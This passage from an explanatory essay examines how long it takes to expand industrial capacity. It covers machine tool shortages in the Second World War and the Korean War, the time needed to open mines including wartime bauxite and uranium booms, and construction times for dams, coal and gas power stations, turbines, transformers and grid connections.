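The magazine applied the same reasoning to the future, and expected machine tools built in 1942 to produce weapons that would see action in late 1943 or 1944. That is a lag of between one and two years, not counting the buyer's wait for the tool. With a nine-month wait, a tool ordered in December 1942 would arrive in September 1943, and its first weapons would reach the fighting between about the autumn of 1944 and the autumn of 1945, when the war was nearly or entirely over. By early 1943, ordering a new tool was therefore of little use unless the buyer could get it ahead of earlier orders, which is another reason to expect the shortage to have ended that year.

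### The Korean War shortage

When the Korean War began in June 1950, American toolmakers were delivering only about $25 million worth of machines a month. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business had expected them to repeat their performance in the Second World War. By January 1952 the toolmakers had raised monthly deliveries to $86 million, but many buyers were still waiting for machines they had ordered in 1950 and 1951.

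| Machine | Buyer or maker | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Surface grinder | Southern Products, Alabama | at least 15 months |
| Turret lathe | O-T-M Supply, Texas | 21 months (8 when ordered) |
| Turret lathes and automatic machines | Warner & Swasey | 15 months to fill all orders |
| Vertical turret lathes | Bullard | 9 to 21 months, depending on size |
| Machines of all kinds | Pratt & Whitney | 1 to 3 years |
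| Special-purpose machines | Pratt & Whitney | mostly over 2 years |

Making a machine tool took 6 to 12 months, so much of the longer waits was time spent in a queue. At Bullard, the shortest wait was for the largest lathe, of which customers had ordered only seven. Engineers also needed months to design each special-purpose machine before anyone could start building it.

Receiving most of the machines did not help much if a few essential ones were missing. Westinghouse needed 3,800 machine tools for a new jet engine. By March 1952 it had 2,000, but it could not begin production without 400 of the missing ones. Buick, which was also preparing to make a jet engine, had cut the list of machines it still needed for its first trial line to 125 essential ones. Toolmakers were offering delivery of some in 1954 and would give no date for others.

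The rules for allocating machine tools excluded many small firms. A company needed a defence contract to get a new machine tool, but it often could not bid for a contract without the tool. A workshop in Rockford, Illinois, lacked the automatic screw machines it needed for defence work. It shrank from 50 employees to five, and 38 other machines stood idle.

A defence contract was not enough either, because for the first 18 months of the war the government had no list ranking programmes by priority. Harold Boyer, who oversaw aircraft production, complained that every programme would end up partly equipped and none would produce anything. When the list appeared in January 1952, 15 programmes shared the top rank. About 275 items ranked below them, in strict rotation between the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. One official said the services had settled that order with a coin toss. Buick's chief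 mechanic called his priority rating "just a hunting license", meaning that it let him look for equipment but did not guarantee he would get it.

### Why it happened again after five years

In 1942, Time magazine warned that wartime production might leave toolmakers with little to do until 1954. After the war, the government sold about 300,000 surplus machine tools for 15 or 20 cents on the dollar, and the market for new ones collapsed. Toolmakers could not keep their workforces together and had to rebuild them in 1950.

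The surplus machines could not cover the needs of even a smaller war. They were scattered and worn, and many could not make jet engines or other new weapons. The government had also passed large numbers to schools for 5 cents on the dollar or less, on terms that often kept the schools from selling them. A high school in Sarasota, Florida, had a lathe it had never uncrated. A programme to recover such machines had located 2,681 by May 1952 and assigned 397 of them to defence work, while the Air Force alone wanted 40,000.

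New machines were also harder to build. Bullard's vertical turret lathe had about 300 parts in the Second World War and about 850 by 1952.

The committee mostly blamed the government. Toolmakers asked it for help in September 1950, but in January 1951 it froze their prices. Because machines took so long to build, many of these prices dated from before the war, and firms were reluctant to expand at a loss. Relief came only in August 1951, after the government ordered a programme in July to end the shortage. Officials credited that programme with nearly doubling output in six months.

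The apparent doubling looks less impressive in the committee's monthly figures because it is measured from July 1951, when shipments dipped sharply. Shipments rose by 60 per cent between January and June, before the directive, and by 45 per cent in the next six months. Earlier help might still have made the whole expansion happen sooner, but the directive did not speed it up.

Comparisons with the Second World War can also be unfair to the toolmakers of the Korean War, because by Pearl Harbor the industry had already been expanding for more than two years. LeBlond, a lathe maker in Cincinnati, increased its shipments faster in the 20 months after the start of the Korean War than in the 20 months after September 1939.

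Car makers were another, more expensive source of supply. In September 1951 the government ordered 757 lathes from Bullard, which was to subcontract the work to Fisher Body, a division of General Motors. Fisher was within weeks of delivering the first lathe when the government cancelled the order in February 1952. A company outside the machine tool industry had therefore come close to its first delivery about five months after the order, although negotiations had begun in January 1951 and may have given it time to prepare. Each Fisher lathe was to cost about $90,000, compared with $38,000 for one built by Bullard.

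The order was cancelled because the Air Force no longer needed the lathes. It had cut its plans from 2,400 aircraft engines a month to 800 and moved the peak from 1953 to 1955. The industry's backlog fell from 23 months in July 1951 to about 13½ in May 1952, partly because toolmakers were producing more and partly because the military was asking for less.

### Heavy presses, then and now

The largest presses took longer than most other machine tools. The Air Force urged the government to start building heavy forging presses in 1942, after Allied engineers found unusually strong one-piece parts in captured German aircraft. The first, an 18,000-ton press, was ready in 1946, too late for the war. In early 1952 the government had recently approved 17 more, at a cost of about $400 million. It expected to test the first of these in late 1953 and finish the rest by late 1954 or early 1955. On that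 plan, the wait would be roughly two to three years. The Air Force was paying, and the designs were partly based on German presses the United States already had.

Forging capacity is still slow to add. *$175 Million Bottleneck*, an article on the aviation news site BoltFlight, describes a delayed press at the French engine maker Safran as a threat to Boeing's efforts to raise production. A new press takes years to build and calibrate, and its owner must then get the parts certified, because a microscopic flaw can destroy an engine. A government could speed up delivery by paying for the press and moving it to the front of the queue. It could do much less to shorten the testing, because an engine maker cannot accept weaker parts the way the wartime Army accepted temporary warehouses.

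## Opening mines and expanding old ones

The metal in tanks, machine tools and presses starts as ore, which is rock containing enough metal to be worth mining. A working mine can often raise its output by adding miners, trucks and shifts. Opening a new mine takes far longer, because geologists have to find and measure the ore before anyone can design the mine.

### From discovery to production

Geologists drill into promising ground and test the rock. After a discovery they drill many more holes to learn the deposit's size, shape and grade (the share of metal in the rock). Engineers use these results in a feasibility study to work out how to mine the ore and whether it would be profitable. The owner then needs permits and finance. Construction crews strip away the rock above the ore or sink shafts to reach it, and build a plant to separate the valuable minerals from the waste. After construction,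 a large mine often takes another one to three years to reach full output.

The data company S&P Global has published the most widely quoted timings. Its analyst Manalo (2023) studied 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) gives the average number of years those mines spent in each stage.

| Metal (mines) | Exploration and studies | Wait for a decision to build | Construction | Total |
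|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

S&P measures a mine's lead time from discovery, which usually comes many years before anyone decides to build. The average mine starts producing a little over two years after that decision, about as long as an ordinary American factory takes. The International Energy Agency (2022) estimates that construction took four to five years at major mines that opened in the 2010s. Its figure may include the wait before building began, and large mines probably take longer anyway.

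### Geology, law and money

Some of the twelve years before a decision to build is unavoidable, because geologists need the results of one round of drilling to decide where to drill next. But the mines in Manalo's sample took from 6 to 32 years, and the slow ones spent much of that time waiting. At the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines, 12 years passed between the end of the feasibility studies and the start of production, while the project changed owners and struggled to raise money.

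MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025) looked at 250 copper and gold projects in the later stages of study and found that 52 per cent had stalled. Half of those had poor economics, and the rest had environmental, social or, less often, governance problems. A government could revive many of the uneconomic projects by guaranteeing a high price, but it would have to win over or override local opponents to revive the others.

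Manalo put permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. This may overstate the difference, because Bonakdarpour and colleagues think environmental studies and consultation can take as long in Canada as in the United States. They think uncertainty is the bigger problem in the United States, because opponents can sue even after a mine has all its permits.

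A mine can take years to open even after a quick permit. Michigan approved the Eagle nickel and copper mine in 2007, just over a year after its feasibility studies ended, but the mine didn't open until 2014. Lawsuits, the financial crisis and a change of owner took up part of those seven years.

The consultancy ERM's *Critical minerals* studied more than 100 projects between 2017 and 2023 and attributed 39 per cent of delays to permitting problems and 36 per cent to technical ones. Even in the countries with the shortest times, including Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos, mines take an average of roughly 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to production, according to Engineering News' *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*.

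### Why the American average fell from 29 years to 19

The three American mines in Manalo's 2023 sample took an average of 13 years to open, less than those in Canada or Australia. In 2024 Bonakdarpour and colleagues put the American average at almost 29 years, the second longest in the world after Zambia's. The American mining industry's trade association supported their study, though S&P took sole responsibility for the analysis.

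The higher average came from adding ten American mines that had not opened. The analysts assumed a 2030 opening for projects with no expected date. The other three mines averaged 13 years, so these ten must have averaged about 34 for all 13 to average 29. One of the ten was Pebble in Alaska, which has no opening date. It counted as taking 40 years because S&P's data date its discovery to 1990, although federal regulators had blocked it in 2023 and it may never open.

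Ten months later, *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) put the American average at 19.1 years, about ten years lower. The likely reason is a different mix of mines rather than faster permitting. Worldwide, Manalo included 20 unopened mines, compared with 141 in the 2024 study, and added mines that had opened in the 1990s after only about six years.

A few mines are enough to move the American average this much. Manalo expected Resolution in Arizona and Donlin in Alaska, neither of which had opened, to take 35 and 37 years to open. The average for these two and the three operating mines from 2023 is 22 years. One more mine from the 1990s that took six years would lower the average to 19.5 years.

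### Have mines become five times slower?

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, July 2026) reported an average lead time of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 years for 29 that had not yet opened, or 16 years for the two groups combined. Manalo described the figure for unopened mines as five times the lead time of the 1990s and attributed most of the delay to permitting.

Much of that increase comes from how he chose the mines. The sample covers only deposits discovered from 1990 on, so a mine that opened in 1999 took at most nine years. Deposits discovered in the same years but developed more slowly appear only in later decades.

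Suppose that prospectors find three deposits every year from 1990, and that one always takes 5 years to become a mine, one 15 and one 25. Nothing ever gets slower, but the average for newly opened mines rises steadily:

| Opening years | Average time from discovery |
|---|---|
| 1990s | 5 years |
| 2000s | 8.3 years |
| 2010s | 13 years |
| 2020 to 2025 | 15 years |

The average in this invented example triples. Manalo's average for real mines also roughly triples, from about 6 years for mines that opened in the 1990s to 17.8 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024. The fivefold increase comes from comparing the quick mines of the 1990s with mines that have not yet opened, which are slow almost by definition.

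Including older discoveries makes the comparison fairer. In an earlier study by Manalo (2024), which included mines discovered in the 1980s, the average rose from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023. This increase of about 40 per cent may still be slightly too high, for the same reason.

The best evidence comes from MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017), which covers 4,676 discoveries made since 1950. The consultancy grouped them by decade of discovery and tracked what share had become mines after a given number of years. Recent discoveries were less likely to become mines and took longer when they did. The average delay had grown to about 20 years, compared with 12.4 years for all discoveries since 1950 that had become mines. Development has slowed, but probably by less than a factor of two.

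Part of the slowdown is geological, because companies mined the richest and most accessible deposits first. The copper content of Chilean ore fell by 30 per cent in 15 years, according to the IEA, so miners there must move more rock for each tonne of copper.

Averages for mines, like those for offices and shops, leave out the projects that fail. Manalo removed the Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador from his list after the government revoked its environmental licence in October 2025. MinEx Consulting estimates that fewer than half of all discoveries become mines.

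### Arkansas bauxite, 1941 to 1943

The fastest way to get more ore is to mine deposits that geologists have already found. During the Second World War, American aircraft makers needed aluminium, which is made from bauxite ore. Much of the bauxite came by sea, and German submarines sank many of the ships, according to the Arkansas Geological Survey. The government turned to Arkansas, where companies had been mining bauxite since the 1890s.

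| Period | Arkansas bauxite output (long tons a year) |
|---|---|
| Pre-war average | 371,000 |
| 1918, the earlier record | 563,000 |
| 1941, estimated | 1,020,000 |
| 1943 | over 6,000,000 |
| August 1943, annual rate | 8,300,000 |

Bauxite production rose about sixfold in two years. Miners dug more in August 1943 than in all of 1918, according to *Wartime Bauxite Mining in Arkansas* (1945).

The head of the War Production Board asked the aluminium company Alcoa to mine in three shifts, and Alcoa brought in thousands of miners from across the country, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Bauxite (Saline County)*. The Metals Reserve Company, a government agency, set prices and bought ore for a stockpile, which drew in new small producers.

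The engineers considered the deposits badly suited to rapid expansion because they were small, irregular and scattered. The scatter may have helped in one way, because many crews could dig in separate places at once. The government began drilling in May 1942 to measure the remaining ore, but the drills arrived late and delayed the work.

The government no longer needed so much ore by the time output peaked. Shipping had become safer, and in late 1943 the War Production Board sharply cut back the larger mines. The small producers stopped when government buying fell, and only the established companies remained by the end of 1945.

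### Premium prices for copper, lead and zinc

High prices achieved much less for copper, lead and zinc. From February 1942 the government paid a premium for output above a quota based on each mine's 1941 production. Copper producers, for example, got 17 cents a pound for the extra metal instead of the ordinary ceiling price of 12 cents. The government wanted to make low-grade ore and old workings worth mining without paying more for metal that companies would have produced anyway.

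American copper mines produced about 960,000 short tons in 1941 and 1.09 million in 1943, a rise of 14 per cent. Output of lead and zinc rose by less than 10 per cent in 1942 and was back near its 1941 level in 1943. Output might have fallen without the premiums, so these figures probably understate the premiums' effect.

The mines were already busy in 1941 and were losing workers to the armed forces and to better-paid jobs in shipyards and aircraft plants. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines to free their workers to mine other metals. The Army also released several thousand soldiers to work underground.

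A large new copper pit took too long to open to help supply the Second World War, unless its owner had started early. At Morenci in Arizona, the mining company Phelps Dodge began stripping the rock above a known deposit in 1937, and the pit began producing in early 1942. The government then paid for an expansion, which could use the same pit, railways and town.

### The American uranium boom

The Manhattan Project had relied mostly on uranium ore already mined in the Congo, so American mines supplied little uranium when the Cold War began. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, the only legal buyer, guaranteed minimum prices for years ahead. It later added bonuses for new mines, paid for access roads and sent out its own geologists.

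| Year | American output (short tons of uranium oxide) |
|---|---|
| 1949 | 180 |
| 1950 | 460 |
| 1955 | 2,800 |
| 1960 | 17,600 |

Uranium output grew nearly 100-fold in 11 years, from a very low base. The first increases came from known deposits on the Colorado Plateau, where miners had worked the same ores for radium and vanadium. Most of the later growth depended on new discoveries.

Some uranium discoveries of the 1950s became mines quickly. In July 1952 the prospector Charlie Steen drilled into rich ore near Moab, Utah, and he was mining it within about six months. The deposit was shallow, the government would buy whatever he dug, and he could start mining before he knew the deposit's full size and explore further as he went. The bigger deposits at Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico, lay deeper, but mines and mills were operating there about three years after the discovery in 1955.

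Three years is about a fifth of Manalo's 15.7-year average, though uranium in sandstone is hard to compare with a large copper deposit. Mine owners also saved time and money by ventilating many mines poorly, and hundreds of miners later developed lung cancer from the radioactive gas radon.

### Wismut in East Germany

The Soviet Union needed uranium even more urgently, because it had few known deposits of its own. Its geologists found uranium in the old silver and cobalt mines of the Ore Mountains in Saxony. A chemist had first identified the element in 1789 in ore from that region. The shafts and tunnels were still there, although some had flooded.

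Soviet authorities began mining in 1946 and placed the mines under a company called Wismut the next year. Production rose from roughly 15 tonnes of uranium in 1946 to 145 in 1947, 320 in 1948, 770 in 1949 and 1,200 in 1950. These figures are for the weight of uranium alone, whereas the American figures are for uranium oxide, which is about 15 per cent oxygen by weight.

At first Wismut got much of its workforce through German labour offices, which conscripted tens of thousands of people, many with no mining experience. Guards controlled the mining districts. Conditions were so bad that many fled. From the late 1940s the company relied increasingly on high wages and extra rations.

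By 1950 Wismut had more than 100,000 workers and produced less than 12 kilograms of uranium per worker that year. With so many workers, it could open many old workings at once and follow narrow veins of ore by hand. Crews often drilled without water, which would have kept down the dust, and thousands later died of lung disease. Wismut found larger deposits around Ronneburg in Thuringia in about 1950, but its first and fastest increases came from the old mines.

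Wismut increased its output about eightyfold in four years. It used coercion to staff the mines, but it could not have produced ore so soon without known deposits and existing tunnels.

### Sinking deep shafts

Miners must sink a new shaft to reach deep ore or coal if no old one reaches it. Only a small crew can work at the bottom. They drill holes in the rock, blast it, wait for the fumes to clear, lift out the rubble and line the walls, then start again a few metres lower. A second crew cannot begin deeper down, and sinking a second shaft alongside the first does not get either to the ore sooner.

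Mine shafts are commonly sunk at two to three metres a day. At 2.5 metres a day, a 1,000-metre shaft takes about 400 days. Before sinking starts, builders need time to install the hoist, and they may spend months freezing wet ground to keep water out. Once the shaft is sunk, miners must then tunnel from it to the ore.

Good rock and an expert crew can make shaft sinking much faster. In March 1962 a crew at the Buffelsfontein gold mine in South Africa sank 381 metres of shaft in one month, or about 12 metres a day. At that rate a 1,000-metre shaft would take less than three months, but a record month is a poor guide to the pace a crew could keep up through water or broken rock.

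The Selby coalfield in Yorkshire gives a better idea of how long a whole deep mine takes. Britain's state coal company had drilled the seam and got through a public inquiry before the government, which wanted coal after the oil crisis, approved the project in 1976. The first coal did not come up until 1983, and full output took several more years. Since the company already had permission and public money, the seven years between approval and first coal went mainly on shafts, tunnels and surface works.

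### Resolution and the attempt to speed up permits

Prospectors discovered the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, more than a kilometre underground. The company developing it started one shaft in 2008 and finished it in 2014 at a depth of about 2.1 kilometres, averaging less than a metre a day through hot, wet rock. The project has also faced a long legal fight.

Native American tribes consider the land above the ore sacred and have fought the Resolution copper mine for years. In March 2026 a court allowed the federal government to transfer the land to the company, and the project's final environmental impact statement was approved. According to Manalo's 2026 study, the mine still needs state permits for water, air and waste, and further lawsuits could delay it. The head of copper at Rio Tinto, the mine's main owner, says production could slip from 2030 to the mid-2030s, about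 40 years after the ore was discovered.

Governments have begun to set deadlines for permits. In 2024 the European Union limited permitting to 27 months for mines it designates as strategic. In April 2025 the US Interior Department announced emergency procedures that would cut a full environmental review to about 28 days. IISD's *Permitting for Critical Minerals*, a toolkit for governments, recommends making the process more predictable as well as faster, with clear milestones and better coordination between agencies.

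Noppe (2025) describes an industry aim of starting production 7 to 10 years after discovery, or even sooner, instead of 15 or 20. Faster permits alone are unlikely to achieve this, because many projects are waiting for higher prices or more drilling. Governments can save the most time on projects where exploration is already complete.

In May 2025, the Interior Department used emergency procedures to approve the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The project reopens old workings on a known deposit, as many of the first mines of the uranium boom did. After the approval, its owner still had to drain the tunnels and restart a mill that had been idle since the 1980s.

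## Hydro, coal and gas power stations

New mines, smelters and factories need electricity, so a country that expands them quickly soon needs more power stations. Most stations have several generating units, each made up of a turbine and the generator it turns. The first unit can supply electricity while crews are still installing the others, so a station may start producing power years before it reaches full output.

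The table gives the time from the start of site work to first power. For some coal stations, the end point is instead the start of regular service, usually a few months later. The times exclude design, approval and site selection, which all came earlier.

| Station | Type | Work began | First power | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dnieprostroi, Soviet Union | hydro | summer 1927 | May 1932 | 4.8 |
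| Hoover, Nevada and Arizona | hydro | April 1931 | October 1936 | 5.5 |
| Grand Coulee, Washington | hydro | July 1933 | March 1941 | 7.7 |
| Fontana, North Carolina | hydro | January 1942 | January 1945 | 3.1 |
| Douglas, Tennessee | hydro | February 1942 | March 1943 | 1.1 |
| Three Gorges, China | hydro | December 1994 | July 2003 | 8.6 |
| Shawnee, Kentucky | coal | January 1951 | spring 1953 | 2.2 |
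| High Marnham, England | coal | late 1955 | late 1959 | about 4 |
| Ferrybridge C, England | coal | 1961 | early 1966 | about 5 |
| Bull Run, Tennessee | coal | 1962 | 1967 | about 5 |
| Intermountain, Utah | coal | late 1981 | mid-1986 | nearly 5 |
| Yuhuan, China | coal | June 2004 | November 2006 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary simple-cycle plant | gas | | | 1 to 2 |
| Ordinary combined-cycle plant | gas | | | 2 to 3 |

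### Dams

Builders have to divert the river before they can build a dam. In a narrow canyon, they drill tunnels to carry it around the site. On a wide river, they put up a temporary wall, called a cofferdam, around one half of the bed, build there, and then repeat this on the other side. Crews pump the site dry, dig down to solid rock and pour the concrete in blocks. When the dam is high enough, they close its gates, and the reservoir has to rise to the turbine intakes before the station can generate power.

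Pouring concrete for Hoover Dam, on the Colorado River, took 24 of the 66 months between the contractor's notice to proceed and the first generator's full operation, according to dates in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Chronology*. Another 25 months passed before the first concrete was poured, and 17 after pouring ended. The contractor also had to work around the seasons. It diverted the river in November 1932 and finished the cofferdams the following spring, well before the floods, according to ENR's *From the Archives*. If it had been a few months late, high water could have delayed the foundations until the next low-water season.

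The concrete limited how fast the dam could rise. Concrete heats up as it sets and can crack as it cools, so the engineers ran cold water through pipes inside it and let crews add only five feet to any block in 72 hours. The dam is 726 feet high, so a full-height block needed about 145 layers and at least 14 months, however many crews were available.

Grand Coulee was a much larger dam on a wider river. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Construction History* describes crews closing off the west side of the Columbia, then the east. They poured the first concrete nearly two and a half years after driving the first stake, and by then the government had changed the plan from a low dam to a high one. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Grand Coulee Powers On*, the first power came on 22 March 1941, from small units meant mainly for the station's own use. The first large generator started that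 October, and two more followed within six months. The last of the original 18 started in 1950.

Dnieprostroi, on the Dnieper River in Ukraine, was the Soviet Union's most ambitious power project of the 1920s. It took nearly five years to produce its first power, slightly less than Hoover Dam. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the Soviet Union imported all the building machinery and the first electrical equipment from the United States. Time magazine reported in January 1930 that General Electric had started on four generators for installation in early 1932. The two-year wait for the generators was long, but it probably did not delay the project because the dam was not ready any sooner.

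Five of Dnieprostroi's nine units were running by the end of 1932. The Presidential Library's *Anniversary of the Dnieper Hydroelectric station Grand opening* dates full power to 1939. After less than five years of construction, the station thus took another seven to reach full power. Slow growth in the factories that were to use the electricity may explain some of that time.

China approved the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze in 1992, after some 40 years of studies. Construction formally began in December 1994, and builders closed off the river almost three years later. According to Power Magazine, the reservoir began filling on 1 June 2003 and the plant first produced power on 10 July. Filling took about a month at Douglas and ten weeks at Fontana, so it was a small part of the total at these dams. Reaching full capacity again took much longer. NS Energy's *Three Gorges Dam hydropower station*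 dates the last of the 32 main generators to July 2012, nine years after first power.

Less famous large dams are slow too. A sample of 245, built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007, took 8.6 years on average from the decision to build to full commercial operation. That period starts earlier and ends later than the one in the table, so the average does not mean that a typical dam took as long to build as Three Gorges. The dams in the sample took 44 per cent longer than planned on average, and eight in ten finished late. Planners did not get better at estimating between 1934 and 2007.

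### Why Douglas was so fast

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and power stations, built Douglas Dam to supply electricity for aluminium. President Roosevelt signed the bill on 30 January 1942, and within a week about 1,800 people were at work. They worked around the clock, seven days a week. According to TVA's *What Democracy Can Do*, construction took 12 months and 17 days, ending when crews closed the gates on 19 February 1943. *What Democracy Can Do* calls this a world record for a project of that size, despite a four-week delay from flooding. The first unit began commercial operation a month after the gates closed, according to the National Park Service's *Douglas Hydroelectric Project* (2017).

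The agency had started preparing long before the bill. Its engineers had examined the site in 1938 and 1939 and drilled 84 test holes in the second half of 1941. It had also just finished Cherokee Dam, about 20 miles away, and could move the drawings, heavy equipment, engineers and construction crews straight to Douglas. Cherokee, which was also built under wartime pressure, had taken about 16 months to reach the same stage, so Douglas took about a fifth less time.

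The engineers could not copy all of Cherokee's design. They kept its sluices, the gated openings that let water through the dam, but excavation showed that the rock below the new dam required a different apron, the concrete floor that takes the force of the falling water. The agency tested new apron shapes on a scale model while construction continued.

The most valuable thing TVA diverted from Cherokee to Douglas was a 30,000-kilowatt generator, which the manufacturer was due to deliver in March 1942. TVA reported that installing it at Douglas made power available a year earlier than would otherwise have been possible. Without it, the dam, finished in February 1943, would have had no working generator until about the spring of 1944. First power would then have taken roughly 26 months, and working day and night on the concrete would have gained little.

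Emergency authority removed a different delay, the one in deciding to build. TVA knew by 1936 that the site was useful but held back, partly because a reservoir would flood some of the best farmland in the area. Tennessee senator Kenneth McKellar fought the project until the attack on Pearl Harbor. TVA then acquired 33,160 acres and moved 525 families and 2,449 graves, nearly all before the dam's gates closed.

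Fontana Dam shows how much the site mattered. TVA began it a month before Douglas, with the same urgency, and needed three years. Fontana was more than twice as high as Douglas, used almost five times as much concrete, and was in a remote gorge at the end of a dirt road. According to TVA's *The Miracle in the Wilderness*, crews first had to widen the road and build a rail spur, and the agency built a town for about 5,000 workers.

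The crews at Fontana placed 11,419 cubic yards of concrete in 24 hours, a national record according to TVA. At that pace they would have placed all 2.8 million cubic yards in eight months. They took much longer, partly because they had to prepare the site and dig before they could pour.

### Coal stations

By the end of the war, TVA had used its largest dam sites and demand was still growing, so TVA turned to coal. A coal station needs no river diversion, and its builders can choose flat ground with good rail links.

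Builders start with foundations and a tall steel frame, because a large boiler hangs from the top of the frame so that it can expand downwards as it heats. Crews then lift the tube panels into place and weld thousands of joints, often in cramped spaces. They fill the boiler with water under pressure to find leaks and later blow steam through the pipes to clear out debris that would damage the turbine. Another crew can erect the turbine at the same time, so the boiler usually determines how long construction takes.

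Small stations have long taken two to three years. The Soviet Union Information Bureau reported in 1928 that four plants of 11 to 44 megawatts, begun in 1925 and 1926, were nearing completion. American utilities kept to this pace with much bigger stations after the Second World War. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began work in January 1951 on its Shawnee station, which supplied a uranium enrichment plant. It had the first unit running about 27 months later and finished the tenth in 1956. TVA started its Colbert station in Alabama later in 1951, with less urgency, and its records show the station going into operation in January 1955, more than three years later.

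Later stations took longer to build. TVA began Bull Run in 1962 and took about five years to bring it into service. This was before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the other environmental laws that people often blame for slow construction. The obvious difference from Shawnee was unit size. Bull Run had a single unit of about 950 megawatts, which was more than five times the size of each of Shawnee's and close to the largest anyone had built.

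Britain had a similar experience. Its 200-megawatt units at High Marnham took about four years to start producing power, and the 500-megawatt units at Ferrybridge C took about five. The state generating board had ordered dozens of 500-megawatt units before the first one ran, so the same design faults turned up at site after site and required a lot of rework.

Size alone cannot explain all of this, because China later built bigger units in half the time. At Yuhuan, on the coast south of Shanghai, the first 1,000-megawatt unit was running 29 months after work began. Its makers used technology licensed from Japanese and German companies that had already built large units. A large boiler needs more welding than a small one, but builders can add welders. Faults in an unfamiliar design take longer to resolve, because engineers find many of them only once the unit is running.

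Site labour also affected how long stations took to build. At Joppa, Illinois, across the Ohio River from Shawnee, a group of private utilities was building another coal station to supply the same enrichment plant. Disputes among the building unions delayed it so badly that the owners replaced the main contractor. In 1969, a British government inquiry into late power stations found poor labour relations and low productivity on site, as well as faulty equipment. Chinese builders had large, experienced crews who moved from one similar station to the next. In 2006, China added about 90 gigawatts of mostly coal-fired capacity, more than the total capacity of Britain's power stations.

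In the United States, regulation mostly lengthened the period before construction. The owners of the Intermountain station in Utah began planning it in the early 1970s and first chose a site near Capitol Reef National Park. The federal government objected over the station's effect on the park's air, and the owners had to move the project to another valley. They broke ground in 1981, and the first unit entered service in 1986. Construction took nearly five years, no longer than at Bull Run, but planning and construction together took more than twelve.

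The rules of the 1970s also required new equipment, such as scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. This added cost and work, though crews could do much of the work while the boiler was being built. Many utilities also slowed construction deliberately, because American electricity demand, which had grown by about 7 per cent a year until 1973, then grew far more slowly, and they no longer needed the stations as soon. Average construction times for the late 1970s and 1980s are therefore weak evidence of how fast those stations could have been built.

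### Gas stations and the queue for turbines

A gas turbine works like a jet engine. In a simple-cycle plant, it turns a generator and the hot exhaust goes up a chimney. The turbine arrives from the factory largely assembled, so the crew on site mainly has to pour foundations, set the machine in place and connect the fuel and wiring. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, which increases the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity from around 40 per cent to around 60. Raising steam requires a boiler, which adds work that a simple-cycle plant avoids. In its forecasts, the US Energy Information Administration has allowed two years for simple-cycle plants and three for combined-cycle plants.

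A country can build many plants at once if the turbines are available. After a summer of blackouts, Egypt signed a contract with the German company Siemens in June 2015 for three combined-cycle stations with a total of 24 gas turbines and 14.4 gigawatts of capacity. Siemens puts the building time at 27.5 months, although 37 months passed between the contract and the official opening. Either is about as long as an ordinary owner takes to build one plant. But Siemens had spare factory capacity because few other customers were ordering large turbines.

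By 2025 the position had reversed. Utilities wanted gas plants to supply data centres and replace old coal stations, and the three main turbine makers all had long queues. GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to raise output to about 20 gigawatts a year in mid-2026, and even at that rate the backlog would take about four years to fill. In May 2025 S&P Global reported that buyers faced waits of up to seven years for some models.

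With a four-year wait for the turbine and another year to install and commission it, construction becomes the shorter part of the lead time. The permits, foundations and gas pipe can all be finished before the turbine arrives.

Turbine makers have been cautious about expanding, for the same reason as the toolmakers of 1940. American companies built close to 200 gigawatts of gas plants in the early 2000s, then almost stopped ordering, which left the makers with idle factories. Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries nevertheless said in 2025 that it would double its capacity over two years. The makers will need more parts as well as more assembly space. The blades nearest the flame have to survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and only a few foundries can cast them. The rotors also need very large forgings, made on presses that are slow to build.

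The queue for turbines may be shorter than it looks. A reservation usually requires only a deposit, and some buyers have probably reserved turbines for data centres that they will never build. The machine tool backlog of 1951 shrank partly because the Air Force cut its plans, and the turbine backlog could shrink in the same way if buyers cut theirs.

### Transformers and grid connections

A finished power station still needs a transformer, which raises the voltage so the electricity can travel long distances. Manufacturers design each large transformer for its place in the grid. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand around a core of special steel, then dry the assembly in an oven and test it at high voltage. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a buyer in August 2026 could expect to wait two to four years for a transformer. The International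 Energy Agency gave a similar upper figure in early 2025 and found that the average wait had almost doubled since 2021.

Data centres also wait for grid power. Lovely cites the property company JLL's estimate that the wait in America averages four years, from the request to the day the utility can deliver. In 2022 it was 12 to 18 months. The shell of the building takes only 18 to 24 months, so a developer who requests power and starts building at the same time may have a finished shell without grid power for two years. In Northern Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years.

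During that time, the utility's engineers calculate whether the existing lines can carry the extra load. If the lines can't, the utility has to plan new lines and substations, get approval, order the equipment and build them. Some of these jobs can overlap, but the utility does not know which transformer to order until the engineers have finished at least part of their study.

New power stations queue separately for permission to supply electricity to the grid. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Lovely cites, more than 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage were seeking connection in the United States at the end of 2025, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power stations. Developers will abandon most of these projects, as they have in the past, but engineers have to study them until they do, and each withdrawal can change which upgrades the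 remaining projects need. In Texas, large customers seeking about 410 gigawatts were in the queue in April 2026, nearly five times the most electricity that the state's main grid has ever supplied at once.

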